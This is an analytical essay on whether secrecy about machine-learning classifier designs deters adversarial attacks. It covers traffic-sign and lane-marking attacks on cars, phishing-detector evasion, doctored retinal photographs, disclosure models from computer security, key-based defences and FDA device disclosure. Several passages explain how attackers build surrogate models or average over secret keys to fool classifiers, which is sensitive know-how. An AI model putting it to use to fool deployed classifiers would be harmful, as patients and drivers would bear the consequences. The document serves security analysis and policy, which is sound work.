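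A hiding attack that must work at all ten moments, and works 90% of the time at each, succeeds overall with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. A faking attack that must work at just one of the ten, and works 10% of the time at each, succeeds with a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The first attack still scores nine times as high as the second on the usual measure, which averages over camera frames.

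If glare spoils an attack in one frame, it probably spoils the next one too, so neighbouring frames are not independent and the real difference is smaller than the formulas suggest. In the extreme case, where an attack works either throughout the approach or not at all, both chances equal p.

In Wang and colleagues' more detailed version of the model, a car has d/(v · t) chances to recognise a sign, where d is the distance from which it can first recognise the sign, v is its speed and t is the time it needs to store a sign. A car has six times as many chances at 5 mph as at 30 mph. If the model is right, the slow tests on the roof made hiding a sign unusually hard, and some attacks that failed there might work on a road.

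The researchers also used the model to estimate what an attacker with full knowledge could do. They printed the stickers, measured how well each attack hid a stop sign from the academic network it was computed for, and calculated the chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach at 25 to 35 mph:

| Attack | Success per frame, averaged over distances | Calculated success over the whole approach |
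|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The RP2 attack hid the sign in every frame at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres. At that range, a car that remembers signs would have recognised and stored it. Although the attackers had the network's weights, two of the three attacks would have failed more than nine times out of ten. The design of the system around the network can therefore block an attack even when nothing about the network is secret.

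Sign memory does not explain all the results, though. The only car without it resisted every attack, and the car that missed stop signs under attack had it. Some other difference between the two systems must have mattered more, perhaps how much their networks differed from the surrogates. Memory also does not make a car safer in general. The same calculation gives SIB's fake stop sign an 87.6% chance of success with the weights and 64.2% without them. A car that detects a fake stop sign might brake suddenly in traffic. Wang and colleagues did not test fake signs on the four cars, so the 6.67% success rate applies only to hiding real signs.

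The three attacks were also not designed to counter the memory. An attacker who knew about it would improve the sticker at the distances where it is weakest, much as Sato and colleagues computed their patch for the whole approach instead of one frame. Such an attacker could learn about the memory from a published design, but could also discover it in an afternoon by testing a rented car with a sign on a pole.

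The difference between 97.5% on openpilot and 6.67% on the closed cars does not isolate the effect of secrecy, because the attacks and test conditions also differed. The openpilot attack used the model's weights, was built for that system, and ran mostly on recorded footage, while the sign attacks were general-purpose, were developed on public surrogates, and were tested on real cars. Measuring the effect of secrecy would require running the same attack on the same car with and without access to the published design. The closest available figures come from different versions of openpilot, where success fell from at least 90% to an average of 63% when the attacker did not have the right network.

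### What criminals do instead

The attackers in all these tests were researchers. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) examines whether criminals use the same methods. Its search of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or the use of gradients.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* analyzes data that a security company provided from its phishing detector, a classifier that looks for websites imitating, say, a bank's login page. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to check by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks known for decades. The paper's website has screenshots of 100 evasive pages.

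This sample could easily have missed the most skilled attackers, because it contained only pages the detector classified with low confidence. A good adversarial example would make the detector label a phishing page harmless with high confidence, and nobody would have sent that page to an expert.

Another case study describes how Facebook detects spam with successive layers of checks, some of which use machine learning. The first layers block attacks at scale, such as long series of test messages. Few messages reach the last layer, where deep networks are most useful. The verdict depends on several layers and comes with a delay, so a spammer can't easily tell which classifier to fool. As with the remembered signs, the system around the network makes attacks harder.

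Even people who deliberately try to fool a hidden classifier may not need gradients. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners were the last to submit and the third-placed team the first, so an attack that uses few queries can still take a lot of human work. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, three gave a cost in money, and none included labour.

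Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that attackers use simple tactics, so companies have not made defences against adversarial examples a priority. They also think a defence can be worthwhile even if it stops only attackers with limited knowledge, since these are more common. Withholding a design would be a defence of this kind, but they don't recommend it. They want companies to share schematics of their systems with researchers, and researchers to publish their code, which had been done for only half of the 88 papers.

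*Real attackers* is a strong phrase for evidence that comes mostly from phishing and spam. Those criminals make money from large numbers of victims and lose little when an attempt fails. A person who wants to crash one particular car or falsify one patient's scan has different reasons to put in effort. The study's presentation was more careful than its title and ended with a statement that the researchers could not prove the claim yet.

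Two other papers agree but add little. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examined eight supposedly real-world cases, most of them from a catalogue kept by the US research organisation MITRE, and separated malicious attacks from tests of real products by academics. It looked for real-world poisoning by an attacker with limited or no knowledge of the model and found none. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on detecting intruders in computer networks, repeats that nobody has concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a detector.

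### How much an empty record proves

An incident database can only contain attacks that somebody recognised and reported. A doctored retinal photograph looks normal, and if the patient loses their sight, the clinic will probably attribute the loss to an ordinary error. After a car leaves its lane, investigators would have to suspect the dirt on the road and have camera footage to test that suspicion. If people recognised one such attack in twenty, there would be a 36% chance that twenty attacks would all go unrecognised. A manufacturer that discovers an attack may prefer to fix the problem without reporting it.

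The lack of recorded attacks is evidence mainly against frequent or crude ones, since somebody would probably have noticed a series of cars ignoring stop signs with strange stickers on them. It doesn't rule out rare or careful attacks, or any that happened after the search was presented in February 2023.

It is also weak evidence about whether secrecy works. Most commercial driving systems are closed, and we would expect no attacks on them if secrecy protected them or if nobody wanted to attack them. Openpilot is more informative because its design was public and Sato and colleagues had also posted the code for their tested attack. More than two years later, the database still held no incident of this kind.

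That may be because the attack is a poor way to hurt somebody. In the easiest version, two people have to stick eight pieces of a patch onto a traffic lane, at five to ten seconds each, and then wait for a car that runs the targeted software. Anyone prepared to do that could instead leave an obstacle on the road, which would work on every car.

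## Whether secrecy or openness leaves a system safer

Withholding a design may stop some attacks, but it can still leave patients and drivers worse off because it also stops outsiders from finding and reporting faults. The third premise of the case for secrecy is that easier attacks would do more harm than those outsiders would prevent. Cryptographers and software engineers were debating this long before anyone attacked a neural network.

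### What Kerckhoffs's principle rules out

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs, a professor of German in Paris, published six rules for military ciphers. One, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher must not require secrecy and must cause no trouble if the enemy gets hold of it. The users have to protect only the key, a short piece of information that they can change quickly. An army that issues the same cipher to many units will eventually lose a copy, and replacing the cipher everywhere is slow and expensive.

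The principle allows a design to be secret as long as the system's security doesn't depend on that secrecy. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, favour openness but accept that a developer who builds in the best available protection and then keeps the design private may well make attacks harder. They object to secrecy as the main protection. Bortsova and colleagues want secrecy only as a supplement, so the principle doesn't settle the dispute.

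It is also hard to apply, because a classifier has no obvious key. The weights come closest, since an attacker needs them to compute the exact gradient. But approximate weights can still help an attacker, unlike a nearly correct key to a good cipher. In the linear example, a surrogate with only 60% of the signs right still produced a fifth of the full shift. Changing the weights is also expensive, because the developer has to retrain and retest the classifier, and a regulator may have to approve it again.

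### Why security researchers favour openness

Hall and colleagues argue that secrecy gives developers a false sense of security and has indirectly weakened designs over decades. Openness lets outsiders look for flaws and publish what they find, so developers of other systems can avoid the same mistakes. A flaw exists whether or not anyone has described it, so hiding the system doesn't prevent a malicious person from finding it.

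Encryption is an example of combining openness with secrecy. NIST chooses encryption methods through competitions held over several rounds, in which every candidate needs a fully public description and anyone may try to break it. Companies then rely on the publicly tested methods to resist attack, but keep the overall design of their products secret.

In coordinated disclosure, a security researcher who finds a flaw first tells the developer privately, then publishes it after allowing time for a repair. Hall and colleagues call telling the developer first a best practice, but say it is also widely accepted that publication should follow. They cite Bruce Schneier's warning that open code improves security only if people study it and developers fix bugs promptly.

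The evidence for this consensus is mostly experience. Hall and colleagues write that much of it lies in folklore and institutional memory, and they don't compare failure rates in open and closed systems. They also identify differences that make the lesson harder to apply to AI. Ordinary software can be separated from the private data it processes, but a trained model can't be fully analysed without its training data, which may be confidential. Publishing the measure a model was trained to optimise can also make it easier to game.

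### When openness helps both sides equally

In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued that under ideal conditions a system is equally secure whether it is open or closed. He based this on a model of how software becomes more reliable as people test it.

Suppose a program has many bugs, and bug i causes a failure in an hour of random testing with a small probability Eᵢ. The probability that nobody has found it after t hours is e^(−Eᵢt). Testers find the frequent bugs early, and the developer removes them. The bugs that matter most after t hours are those that appear about once in t hours, since the more frequent ones have gone and the rarer ones seldom cause trouble. In a large program, the probability of a failure in the next hour is then roughly

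K / t

where K depends on the quality of the original code. A program that should run for 10,000 hours between failures needs about 10,000 hours of testing.

Now let secrecy make every bug λ times as hard to find. If the developer's staff tested the program with full access and an attacker has none, the attacker's chance of finding a bug in the next hour falls to K/(λt). But if the defenders also worked without access, their t hours were worth only t/λ, and the attacker's chance is

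K / (λ · t/λ) = K / t

which is the same as for an open program. Secrecy slowed both sides equally.

A real company falls between these cases, because its own staff can see the design and its customers can't. If staff test for a hours with access and honest outsiders test for b hours without it, the formula becomes K/(λa + b). Anderson expected b to dominate for mass-market software, where a few dozen employees test a program before tens of thousands of volunteers do. A retinal classifier is unlikely to attract such a crowd. If its developer tests for 10,000 hours, nobody else tests it, and λ is 5, the secret design is as hard to attack as an open one with 50,000 hours of testing. Publication would have to attract 40,000 hours of honest outside work just to break even. (Anderson cites an estimate of 3 to 5 for λ in mature software. Nobody has measured it for classifiers.)

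The later paper, Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, spells out the assumptions. There must be many independent bugs, testers must find them at random, and developers must fix each one as soon as somebody finds it. Anderson didn't think real systems met these conditions. He presented the result as a way to find out which departures from them favour one side.

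One departure is that companies are slow to fix reported flaws. Anderson reports that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe software only when customers had reported them eight times. His group once gave a company nine months before publishing a flaw, and the company spent all of it arguing about which department was to blame. He thought companies might do little without the threat of publication.

Bugs can also be related, so that finding one leads to others. Banks had used special processors to protect cash machine PINs for about 20 years, and few people outside the industry had paid attention to the obscure design. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology suddenly became largely ineffective. The banks had been relying on equipment that nobody hostile had examined, although a supporter of secrecy can point to the 20 years before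 the attacks were published.

Anderson also compared Windows with the open system GNU/Linux. Each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users and should therefore have had far more testing. Anderson inferred that GNU/Linux compensated for having fewer users with better code or more effective testing. This is weak evidence for openness, because the number of reported flaws also depends on how hard people look for them and how willing they are to report them.

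### Which side learns more

Anderson's model treats all disclosures alike. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, instead classified them by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders. Swire wanted to explain why computer security experts distrust secrecy while soldiers depend on it. The table gives the four cases, each with an example from the retinal classifier:

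| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | "Public domain": the name of a popular architecture | "Open source": error rates for each type of camera |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | "Military": weights whose weaknesses nobody can repair | "Information sharing": the trigger of a backdoor in a public dataset |

The examples are judgements, and some could belong elsewhere in the table. For instance, publishing an unusual architecture would help attackers more than publishing a popular one. But the table shows why a single answer for "the design" is unlikely to be right.

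Swire argues that secrecy works best against a first attack and loses its value when attackers can probe a system repeatedly and easily. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) notes that his model has a variable, L, for how much an attacker learns from each attempt. Swire added on the Full Disclosure mailing list that attackers in computer security also tell each other what they have learned.

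On these criteria, secrecy would do little to protect a filter on a public website. It would do more to protect a retinal classifier in a clinic, unless a criminal can buy the device and experiment on it at home.

Swire also asked how defenders receive a warning. Publication helps them most when there are many of them, nobody can reach only the honest ones, and nobody can order them to act. That describes the scattered developers who train on the same public dataset, so it makes sense to warn them publicly about poisoned images. A medical device manufacturer usually knows its customers and can contact them directly, which is closer to the military case, where defenders can share a warning without telling the enemy.

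### Weaknesses without a patch

Both models depend on defenders using what they learn. Defenders fix an ordinary bug by rewriting a few lines of code and sending out an update. An adversarial example doesn't reveal a faulty line of code, so the developer can't simply remove the weakness.

Disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, but Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) that AI researchers cannot assume the same about publishing their own work. The balance depends partly on whether an adequate defence is possible and whether attackers would have discovered the knowledge anyway. Hall and colleagues mention a similar suggestion that biosecurity may be a better comparison than computer security, since vulnerabilities in biosecurity, like those in AI, are hard to fix.

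The usual way to make a classifier more resistant to attack is to train it on adversarial examples. Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021) tested this in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, using three classifiers that started from ImageNet weights. They computed ten universal perturbations against each classifier, added them to half of its training images and trained it further. They then computed a new perturbation against the retrained classifier, and repeated the procedure five times.

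| Classifier | Answers changed before retraining | Answers changed after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 92.2% | 82.1% |
| Chest X-rays | 81.7% | 46.7% |
| Retinal scans | 70.2% | 13.1% |

The improvement on X-rays is less than it seems. Half of the test images showed pneumonia, and the retrained classifier labelled most of the altered images normal, so it still missed most of the pneumonia. Retraining worked much better for retinal scans, though the attack still made the classifier find disease in about 40% of healthy eyes. Retraining also worked better against perturbations designed to produce one particular answer. On skin images, these succeeded about 95% of the time before retraining and 30% afterwards.

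Retraining didn't reduce accuracy on ordinary images, so it may be worth doing. But Anderson assumes that a bug disappears once somebody finds it, and retraining does far less than that. If defenders can't remove a weakness, publication makes the attacker's search λ times as easy without helping the defenders.

Having many weaknesses in a system puts the defender at a greater disadvantage. Anderson described a system with a million bugs, each appearing once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker needs about a thousand hours to find one. A defender who tests for a million hours will find only about a thousand, and so has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the attacker's bug first. A classifier with adversarial examples near almost every photograph is in a similar position, and gradients let the attacker find them far faster than a random search would.

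Accidental faults fit Anderson's assumptions better than adversarial examples do, because an outsider's report can lead to a real repair. If a classifier misses disease in photographs from a new camera, for example, the developer can add such photographs to the training data or tell clinics not to use the camera. The case for openness is therefore stronger for accidental faults, even when both problems occur in the same product.

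### What the choice depends on

A simple calculation shows how publication could affect both attacks and accidents. All the numbers in it are invented for illustration.

An attack pays when the gain times the probability of success exceeds the cost. Suppose an insurer's employee saves $2,000 with each photograph that wrongly passes as healthy. Each attempt costs $200 in time and risk of discovery, and preparing the attack costs a further fixed amount:

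| | Design secret | Design published |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | $30,000 | $3,000 |
| Success per photograph | 30% | 90% |
| Expected profit per photograph, before preparation | $400 | $1,600 |
| Photographs needed to recover the preparation cost | 75 | 2 |

If a classifier's design is secret, only someone who can doctor photographs on a large scale would bother to attack it. Publishing the design makes an attack worthwhile even for someone who wants to falsify only two photographs, unless that person has an easier way to cheat.

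Now suppose the same classifier has an accidental fault that makes it miss disease in 20 patients a year. The developer alone would find the fault after three years, but outsiders with the published design would find it after one. Publication then spares 40 patients. Suppose also that a successful attack harms 200 patients, and that the device stays in use for ten years. If publication raises the yearly probability of such an attack by Δq, it harms an expected

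200 × 10 × Δq = 2,000 × Δq

additional patients. The two effects are equal when Δq is 0.02. If publication raises the yearly probability from 1% to 2%, it harms 20 patients and spares 40. If it raises it from 1% to 5%, it harms 80.

If an auditor with confidential access finds the fault after 18 months, the audit spares 30 patients and hardly helps attackers. Confidential access is then better than publication if publication would raise the yearly attack probability by more than half a percentage point.

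Nobody has good estimates of these quantities for a real product, and Δq can't be estimated from the absence of recorded attacks. Under this calculation, supporters of publication have to argue that there are faults outsiders would find much sooner than staff or auditors, while supporters of secrecy have to argue that there are attackers who would act only if the design were public.

### What Bortsova and colleagues would withhold

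Bortsova and colleagues recommend that developers of medical systems intended for clinics take active precautions if users might have a motive, financial or otherwise, to manipulate the output and could alter the input unnoticed. They consider this especially important when the system strongly affects clinical or financial decisions.

Secrecy is one of these. They would withhold the architecture, the starting weights, the names of any public datasets, and details of the patients, scanner types and imaging protocols in the training data. They would not hide how the developer evaluated the system or what the evaluation data were like, because hiding this would make it harder to ensure that the system is safe. They also suggest using an unusual architecture, random starting weights and less public data, as long as accuracy doesn't drop significantly. These measures are meant to complement explicit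 defences against adversarial examples. Berghoff and colleagues likewise conclude that no single protective measure is enough.

Keeping the evaluation public only partly answers the objection that secrecy hides faults. A clinic needs to know whether a classifier has learned from patients and cameras like its own. If the developer withholds the range of patients and cameras in the training data, the clinic has to rely on the evaluation data. It then needs separate results for each patient group and camera, not just an overall AUC.

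As a second exception, Bortsova and colleagues advise companies not to publish how they test a closed product's resistance to attacks, including which attacks they tried. The public would then learn how accurate the product is on ordinary images but not how well the company had tested it against an attacker, so a regulator or auditor would have to check the testing.

Hirano and colleagues object to closed medical models in general, though not to this advice specifically. They argue that closing models slows the development and clinical use of medical classifiers. Medical images are scarce, so institutions have to collaborate to reach high accuracy, and many developers start from public networks. They also doubt that a model meant for real use can stay closed, and point out that attackers can attack a model using only its outputs.

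The argument about development applies mostly to research. A company could use public networks, publish its early experiments and still withhold the final weights of the version it sells. But if every company did this, researchers would have fewer good models to build on, and no single company would account for that loss when deciding what to withhold.

Hirano and colleagues' own measurements give some support to keeping a classifier's architecture secret. They computed universal perturbations on Inception V3, where these changed 92.2% of answers on skin images, 81.7% on X-rays and 70.2% on retinal scans. When they tried the same perturbations on classifiers with six other architectures, the averages fell to about 45%, 10% and 2%. An attacker who picked the wrong architecture would have failed almost completely on retinal scans. Still, all seven architectures were well-known public designs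 that an attacker could try in turn.

### Testing against an attacker who knows everything

Researchers who test defences usually assume that the attacker knows all about them. The 2019 guidelines by Carlini and others, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, as summarised by Bortsova and colleagues, call for a precise threat model and for attacks adapted to the defence by someone with full access to it. They also recommend checking the attack itself. For example, if an attack with many steps does worse than one with a single step, the researchers have probably made a mistake.

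Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, show how often weaker tests overstate a defence's accuracy. They attacked thirteen defences from recent papers at three leading machine learning conferences and reduced each one's accuracy well below what its paper had claimed. Nearly all the papers had already reported attacks adapted to their defence, but many had reused an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without working out how to change it for the new one.

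For each defence, Tramèr and colleagues read the paper and the source code, formed hypotheses about why it might fail, and built an attack aimed at its weakest part. One defence kept only the largest outputs in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero. This made the network's answers change abruptly after tiny changes to the input, so an attacker could no longer use the gradient to work out how to alter the input. In some cases, the researchers found it easier to attack without the gradient, using only the classifier's scores or labels. They needed no new techniques for any of the thirteen defences, but said that this work cannot be automated because every defence requires its own analysis.

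Openness helped expose weaknesses in the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked. The developers had all published their code or supplied it on request. All but one of the teams replied when contacted, and those that replied accepted that the attacks worked. If the code had been secret, people might have kept trusting defences that barely improved on an unprotected classifier.

A manufacturer can let testers run the same attacks without publishing its product, by giving them the weights, the code and a description of the defence in confidence. The test then shows how the product would fare if its design leaked, which is the concern behind Kerckhoffs's principle. However, a closed product gets this kind of test only if its maker or a regulator arranges one, whereas Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences themselves, without needing an invitation.

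Bortsova and colleagues add that a worst-case test may not show how likely an attack is to succeed in practice. They recommend also testing with attacks built on surrogate models that differ from the target in architecture, starting weights and training data. A developer can run both tests. If a classifier withstands a surrogate attack but fails completely once the tester has its weights, its safety depends on secrecy, and the developer should know that before selling it.

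### Keeping only a small key secret

Some researchers have tried to give classifiers a secret key, so that developers could publish the rest of the design. In a simple version, the developer rearranges the pixels of every training photograph in an order that serves as the key, and the device applies the same order to each new photograph before classifying it. An attacker may know the architecture, the training data and the method, but not the order.

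For a linear classifier, this achieves nothing. Let w be the weights that training finds on ordinary photographs, and let P stand for the secret rearrangement. Training on rearranged photographs finds the same weights in the new order, Pw. The score of a photograph x is then

(Pw) · (Px) = w · x

because both lists have been shuffled in the same way. The classifier gives exactly the same answers as one without a key, so the attacker can ignore the key and use an ordinary surrogate. The number of possible keys doesn't matter, since the attacker never needs to guess one.

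Shuffling has more effect on a convolutional network, because it destroys many of the local patterns that the network uses. The network has to learn different ones, so an ordinary surrogate may resemble it less. This could lower R, the agreement between the two gradients, but shuffling also tends to lower accuracy. Designers of such defences therefore often shuffle pixels only within small blocks, which preserves the overall picture. A block of 16 pixels still has about 21 trillion possible orders.

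An attacker who doesn't know the secret key can train several surrogates, each with a different random key, and average their gradients. Tramèr and colleagues describe such averaging as a standard attack on classifiers with random components. An alteration that works for most keys has a good chance of working for the secret one too. An attacker who can query the device doesn't need surrogates, because the device applies the secret key to every photograph the attacker submits.

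AprilPyone MaungMaung and Hitoshi Kiya developed one of the better-known defences, which transforms small blocks of pixels with a secret key. They reported that it held up well against gradient attacks by someone who lacked the key. In *Ensemble of Key-Based Models* (2021), they acknowledged that such defences were not effective enough against attacks that use only a classifier's outputs, and proposed training several classifiers with different keys and combining their outputs by vote.

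A key also has to be stored somewhere in the device. If every device has the same key, an attacker who extracts it from one device can attack them all, as with the weights. Separate keys would limit the damage to a single device, but in this scheme each key needs its own trained network. Unlike changing a cipher's key, which doesn't affect what the recipient reads, changing this kind of key can change a diagnosis. The manufacturer would therefore have to show that each of thousands of slightly different classifiers is accurate enough for patients.

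### What outsiders need to see

The case for outside scrutiny is strongest where outsiders have already found harmful faults. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) describes one in a commercial algorithm that helped US health systems choose patients for extra care. Among patients with the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. The algorithm used the predicted cost of care as a proxy for illness. Less money was spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same level of need, so the algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were.

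A second case is a widely used program from the company Epic that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues reported that its AUC was 0.63 for patients at the University of Michigan's hospital, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

Neither program reads images, but both could harm patients without any attacker, and the developers' own checks had not caught the faults. The outsiders could compare each program's output with what happened to real patients. They didn't need the developer to publish the program, and weights without patient records would not have revealed either fault. Obermeyer and colleagues did need to know what the algorithm had learned to predict, since this explained the bias. A developer who hides every detail of training may also hide such a mistake.

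Publishing data can also expose the people it describes. Hall and colleagues recall how companies and public bodies released "anonymised" records, including the viewing histories of Netflix customers, until researchers showed they could identify people in them. The research improved later practice, but nobody could take back the records already published. A hospital that releases retinal photographs for scrutiny runs a similar risk.

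Restricted disclosure is meant to provide the benefit of scrutiny without these losses. An auditor under a confidentiality agreement could receive the weights, the code, a description of the training data and access to patient records at a few hospitals. With the weights, the auditor could run PGD against the complete product, including any cropping and compression. The records would let them calculate error rates separately for each camera, hospital and group of patients, and the training data would let them look for wrong labels and for patients who appear in both the training and test sets. In Anderson's formula, an hour of this full-access testing counts λ times as much as an hour of outside testing without that access.

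The quality of those hours is less certain. Anderson warned that vendor-paid evaluators are often much worse at finding flaws than the people who attack a product after its release. He also described software that seemed very reliable after one person had tested it at length, until a second tester quickly found several more bugs. Several auditors with different skills would therefore be better than one, though each extra copy of the weights could leak.

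An auditor must also be able to publish the results. Hall and colleagues note that companies often commit in advance to releasing an outside auditor's report. The report can describe a fault and whom it affects without disclosing the weights. The auditor could delay publishing the details of a weakness that an attacker could exploit, to give the developer time to repair it, but would need to set a fixed deadline so that the developer could not postpone the repair for years.

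Letting developers decide what is too dangerous to disclose creates a conflict of interest. In *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, Swire treats the effects of disclosure on security and on competition as largely independent considerations. A company may thus want to hide a design from its rivals and give security as the reason. Anderson saw signs of this when an antitrust settlement required Microsoft to share technical information with competitors but let it withhold anything that might prejudice security. He wrote that Microsoft was finding that many more parts of its systems were relevant to security than it had previously thought.

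## What authorised medical devices disclose

Medical device manufacturers in the United States already practise a form of restricted disclosure. They give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a detailed file on each new device, including much of what an attacker would want to know, and the public gets a short summary. The summary often omits even the device's accuracy, which would be of little use to an attacker.

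### What the FDA receives

Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, known as the predicate. Loganathan, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Current state of Food and Drug Administration-approved artificial intelligence/machine learning medical devices*, counted 1,016 AI devices on the FDA's public list, and 96.5% had taken this route. Another 3% took the De Novo route, for new kinds of device without a predicate. Fewer than 1% went through premarket approval, which requires the most evidence.

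The predicate for a 510(k) clearance doesn't have to use machine learning. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) covers the 168 devices that the agency authorised in 2024. Those cleared through 510(k) relied on 141 different predicates, about a third of which were not machine learning devices. The median 510(k) review took 151 days, compared with 372 for De Novo.

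The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, published in draft in January 2025, recommends what the file should contain. Such guidance does not bind manufacturers, even in its final form. Under the draft, a manufacturer should describe its model in enough detail for a competent practitioner to build an equivalent one. For a retinal classifier like the one Finlayson and colleagues built, the file would give the architecture, the learning rate and the steps for preparing each photograph before classification. It would also show how the error fell during training, disclose that training started from ImageNet weights, and explain how the manufacturer chose the probability above which the device refers a patient.

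An attacker with this file could build a very good surrogate model, because they would not have to guess the architecture or the starting weights, the two choices that made the most difference in Bortsova and colleagues' retinal experiment. The attacker might still lack the exact weights, because the FDA includes "model parameters" in its list but doesn't specify whether this means the complete set of weights.

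The draft also says manufacturers should explain who labelled the images and how they settled disagreements, and the FDA recommends that each person label them without seeing the others' answers. The test images should generally come from different hospitals than the training images, and the agency suggests at least three sites in different parts of the country. The manufacturer should also report results separately by sex, age, race, ethnicity, hospital and equipment, including the brand of camera. If a classifier misses disease in photographs from one brand, these results can reveal it before the device reaches a clinic, provided the manufacturer tested that brand.

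A device may perform worse with a camera that comes out after the device is authorised. The FDA acknowledges that performance may decline as patients and equipment change, but it generally doesn't require a monitoring plan for a 510(k) device. Manufacturers must still report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions.

Under this arrangement, the agency gets less than a full-access auditor would. Reviewers get descriptions and test results, but the draft's sections on the model and on cybersecurity don't list a working copy that reviewers could attack themselves among the requested materials. Their judgment therefore depends on which tests the manufacturer chose to run.

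### Which attacks manufacturers should consider

In the draft's section on cybersecurity, the FDA names seven threats to AI devices. They include data poisoning, "model evasion" (the FDA's term for attacks with adversarial examples) and model copying. An intruder might also steal patients' data, make a model biased, or slowly shift the input data until the model's answers get worse. The seventh threat is deliberate overfitting, which makes a model learn the quirks of its training data instead of patterns that hold for new patients.

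The FDA suggests protections against several of these threats. To prevent poisoning, a manufacturer could check where its data came from, look for anomalies and use hashes to detect altered files. To protect against evasion, it could train the model on adversarial examples and check that each input matches the expected pattern. The agency warns that adversarial training can reduce accuracy and asks manufacturers to explain how they dealt with this.

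Hirano and colleagues found that retraining helped a great deal on retinal scans but little on skin images, so a manufacturer can't assume that this protection will work. Input checks would probably stop someone who feeds a device random noise to work out its weights, but they are less likely to stop a doctored photograph, because it looks like any other photograph.

The recommended tests have a similar gap. At a minimum, the FDA recommends fuzz testing, in which testers send the software malformed input, and penetration testing, in which they try to break into it. An adversarial photograph is a well-formed file, and an insurer's employee can submit one without breaking in. A manufacturer could therefore run both tests without computing an adversarial example. However, it must also explain why its tests suit the risks of its model, so a reviewer could object if nobody had tried an attack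 like PGD.

The draft describes copying a model as a danger to intellectual property, privacy and the model's continued performance. It doesn't mention that an attacker can use the copy to compute adversarial examples, which is the main reason copying matters to patients. A hidden watermark, one of the suggested protections, helps a company prove that a copied model is its own but doesn't stop anyone from using the copy in an attack.

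The agency does not suggest keeping the design from the public as a protection, and later in the same draft it asks manufacturers to publish part of the design.

### What the public summary should contain

The FDA publishes a summary for most of the devices it authorises. By regulation, a 510(k) summary must be detailed enough for a reader to understand why the agency found the device equivalent to its predicate. A clinic that wants to know whether the device will work on its own patients needs different information, and the draft would add some of it. The table compares what the agency recommends for each audience:

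| Item | File for the FDA | Public summary |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Full description | Class of model, such as a convolutional neural network |
| Weights | "Model parameters" | Not mentioned |
| Training data | Sources, labelling, division into subsets, storage | Size, source and patients' characteristics |
| Training procedure | Method, settings and any pre-training | Not mentioned |
| Evaluation | Study plans and results for each subgroup | Description of the test data, measures of uncertainty |
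| Attacks | Threat model, risk assessment, tests and protections | Not mentioned |

Under the draft, manufacturers should leave out anything that identifies patients, and may leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The draft has no separate exception for details that would help an attacker.

The FDA also suggests, but doesn't require, that manufacturers include a model card, which is a short description of a model under standard headings, written for readers without technical training. The suggested card goes further than the summary, giving the device's accuracy, its known biases and the groups of patients missing from its data. It also has entries for the model's architecture, the sources of the training data and the equipment that recorded them, and it mentions that a manufacturer might identify pre-trained models.

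The FDA wrote a sample public summary for a fictional device that screens for "Disease X" by reading electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. The summary describes a convolutional network trained on data from 30,000 patients from two hospital networks and tested on 25,000 patients from five health systems. In the test, the device detected 84% of patients with the disease and correctly cleared 83% of those without it.

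The summary then translates these percentages for readers. If 200 out of 1,000 patients have the disease, the device finds

1,000 × 0.20 × 0.84 = 168

of them and misses 32. It also raises a false alarm for

1,000 × 0.80 × 0.17 = 136

healthy patients. Of the 304 patients with a positive result, only 55% have the disease. A doctor needs to know this before acting on a positive result, while an attacker can't compute a gradient from any of these numbers.

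The only information about attacks in the invented summary is that the manufacturer tested the device's cybersecurity and gave the FDA the documents. This is consistent with Bortsova and colleagues' advice not to publish how a company tests a product's resistance to attack. The model card conflicts with their advice on most other points, because it has entries for design details they would withhold.

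Such a card does less harm when the design is ordinary. An attacker would probably guess that a retinal classifier was pre-trained, and in Bortsova and colleagues' experiment that was enough to do serious damage even with the wrong architecture. Disclosing an unusual design would do more harm, but the company could probably call it a trade secret and leave it out.

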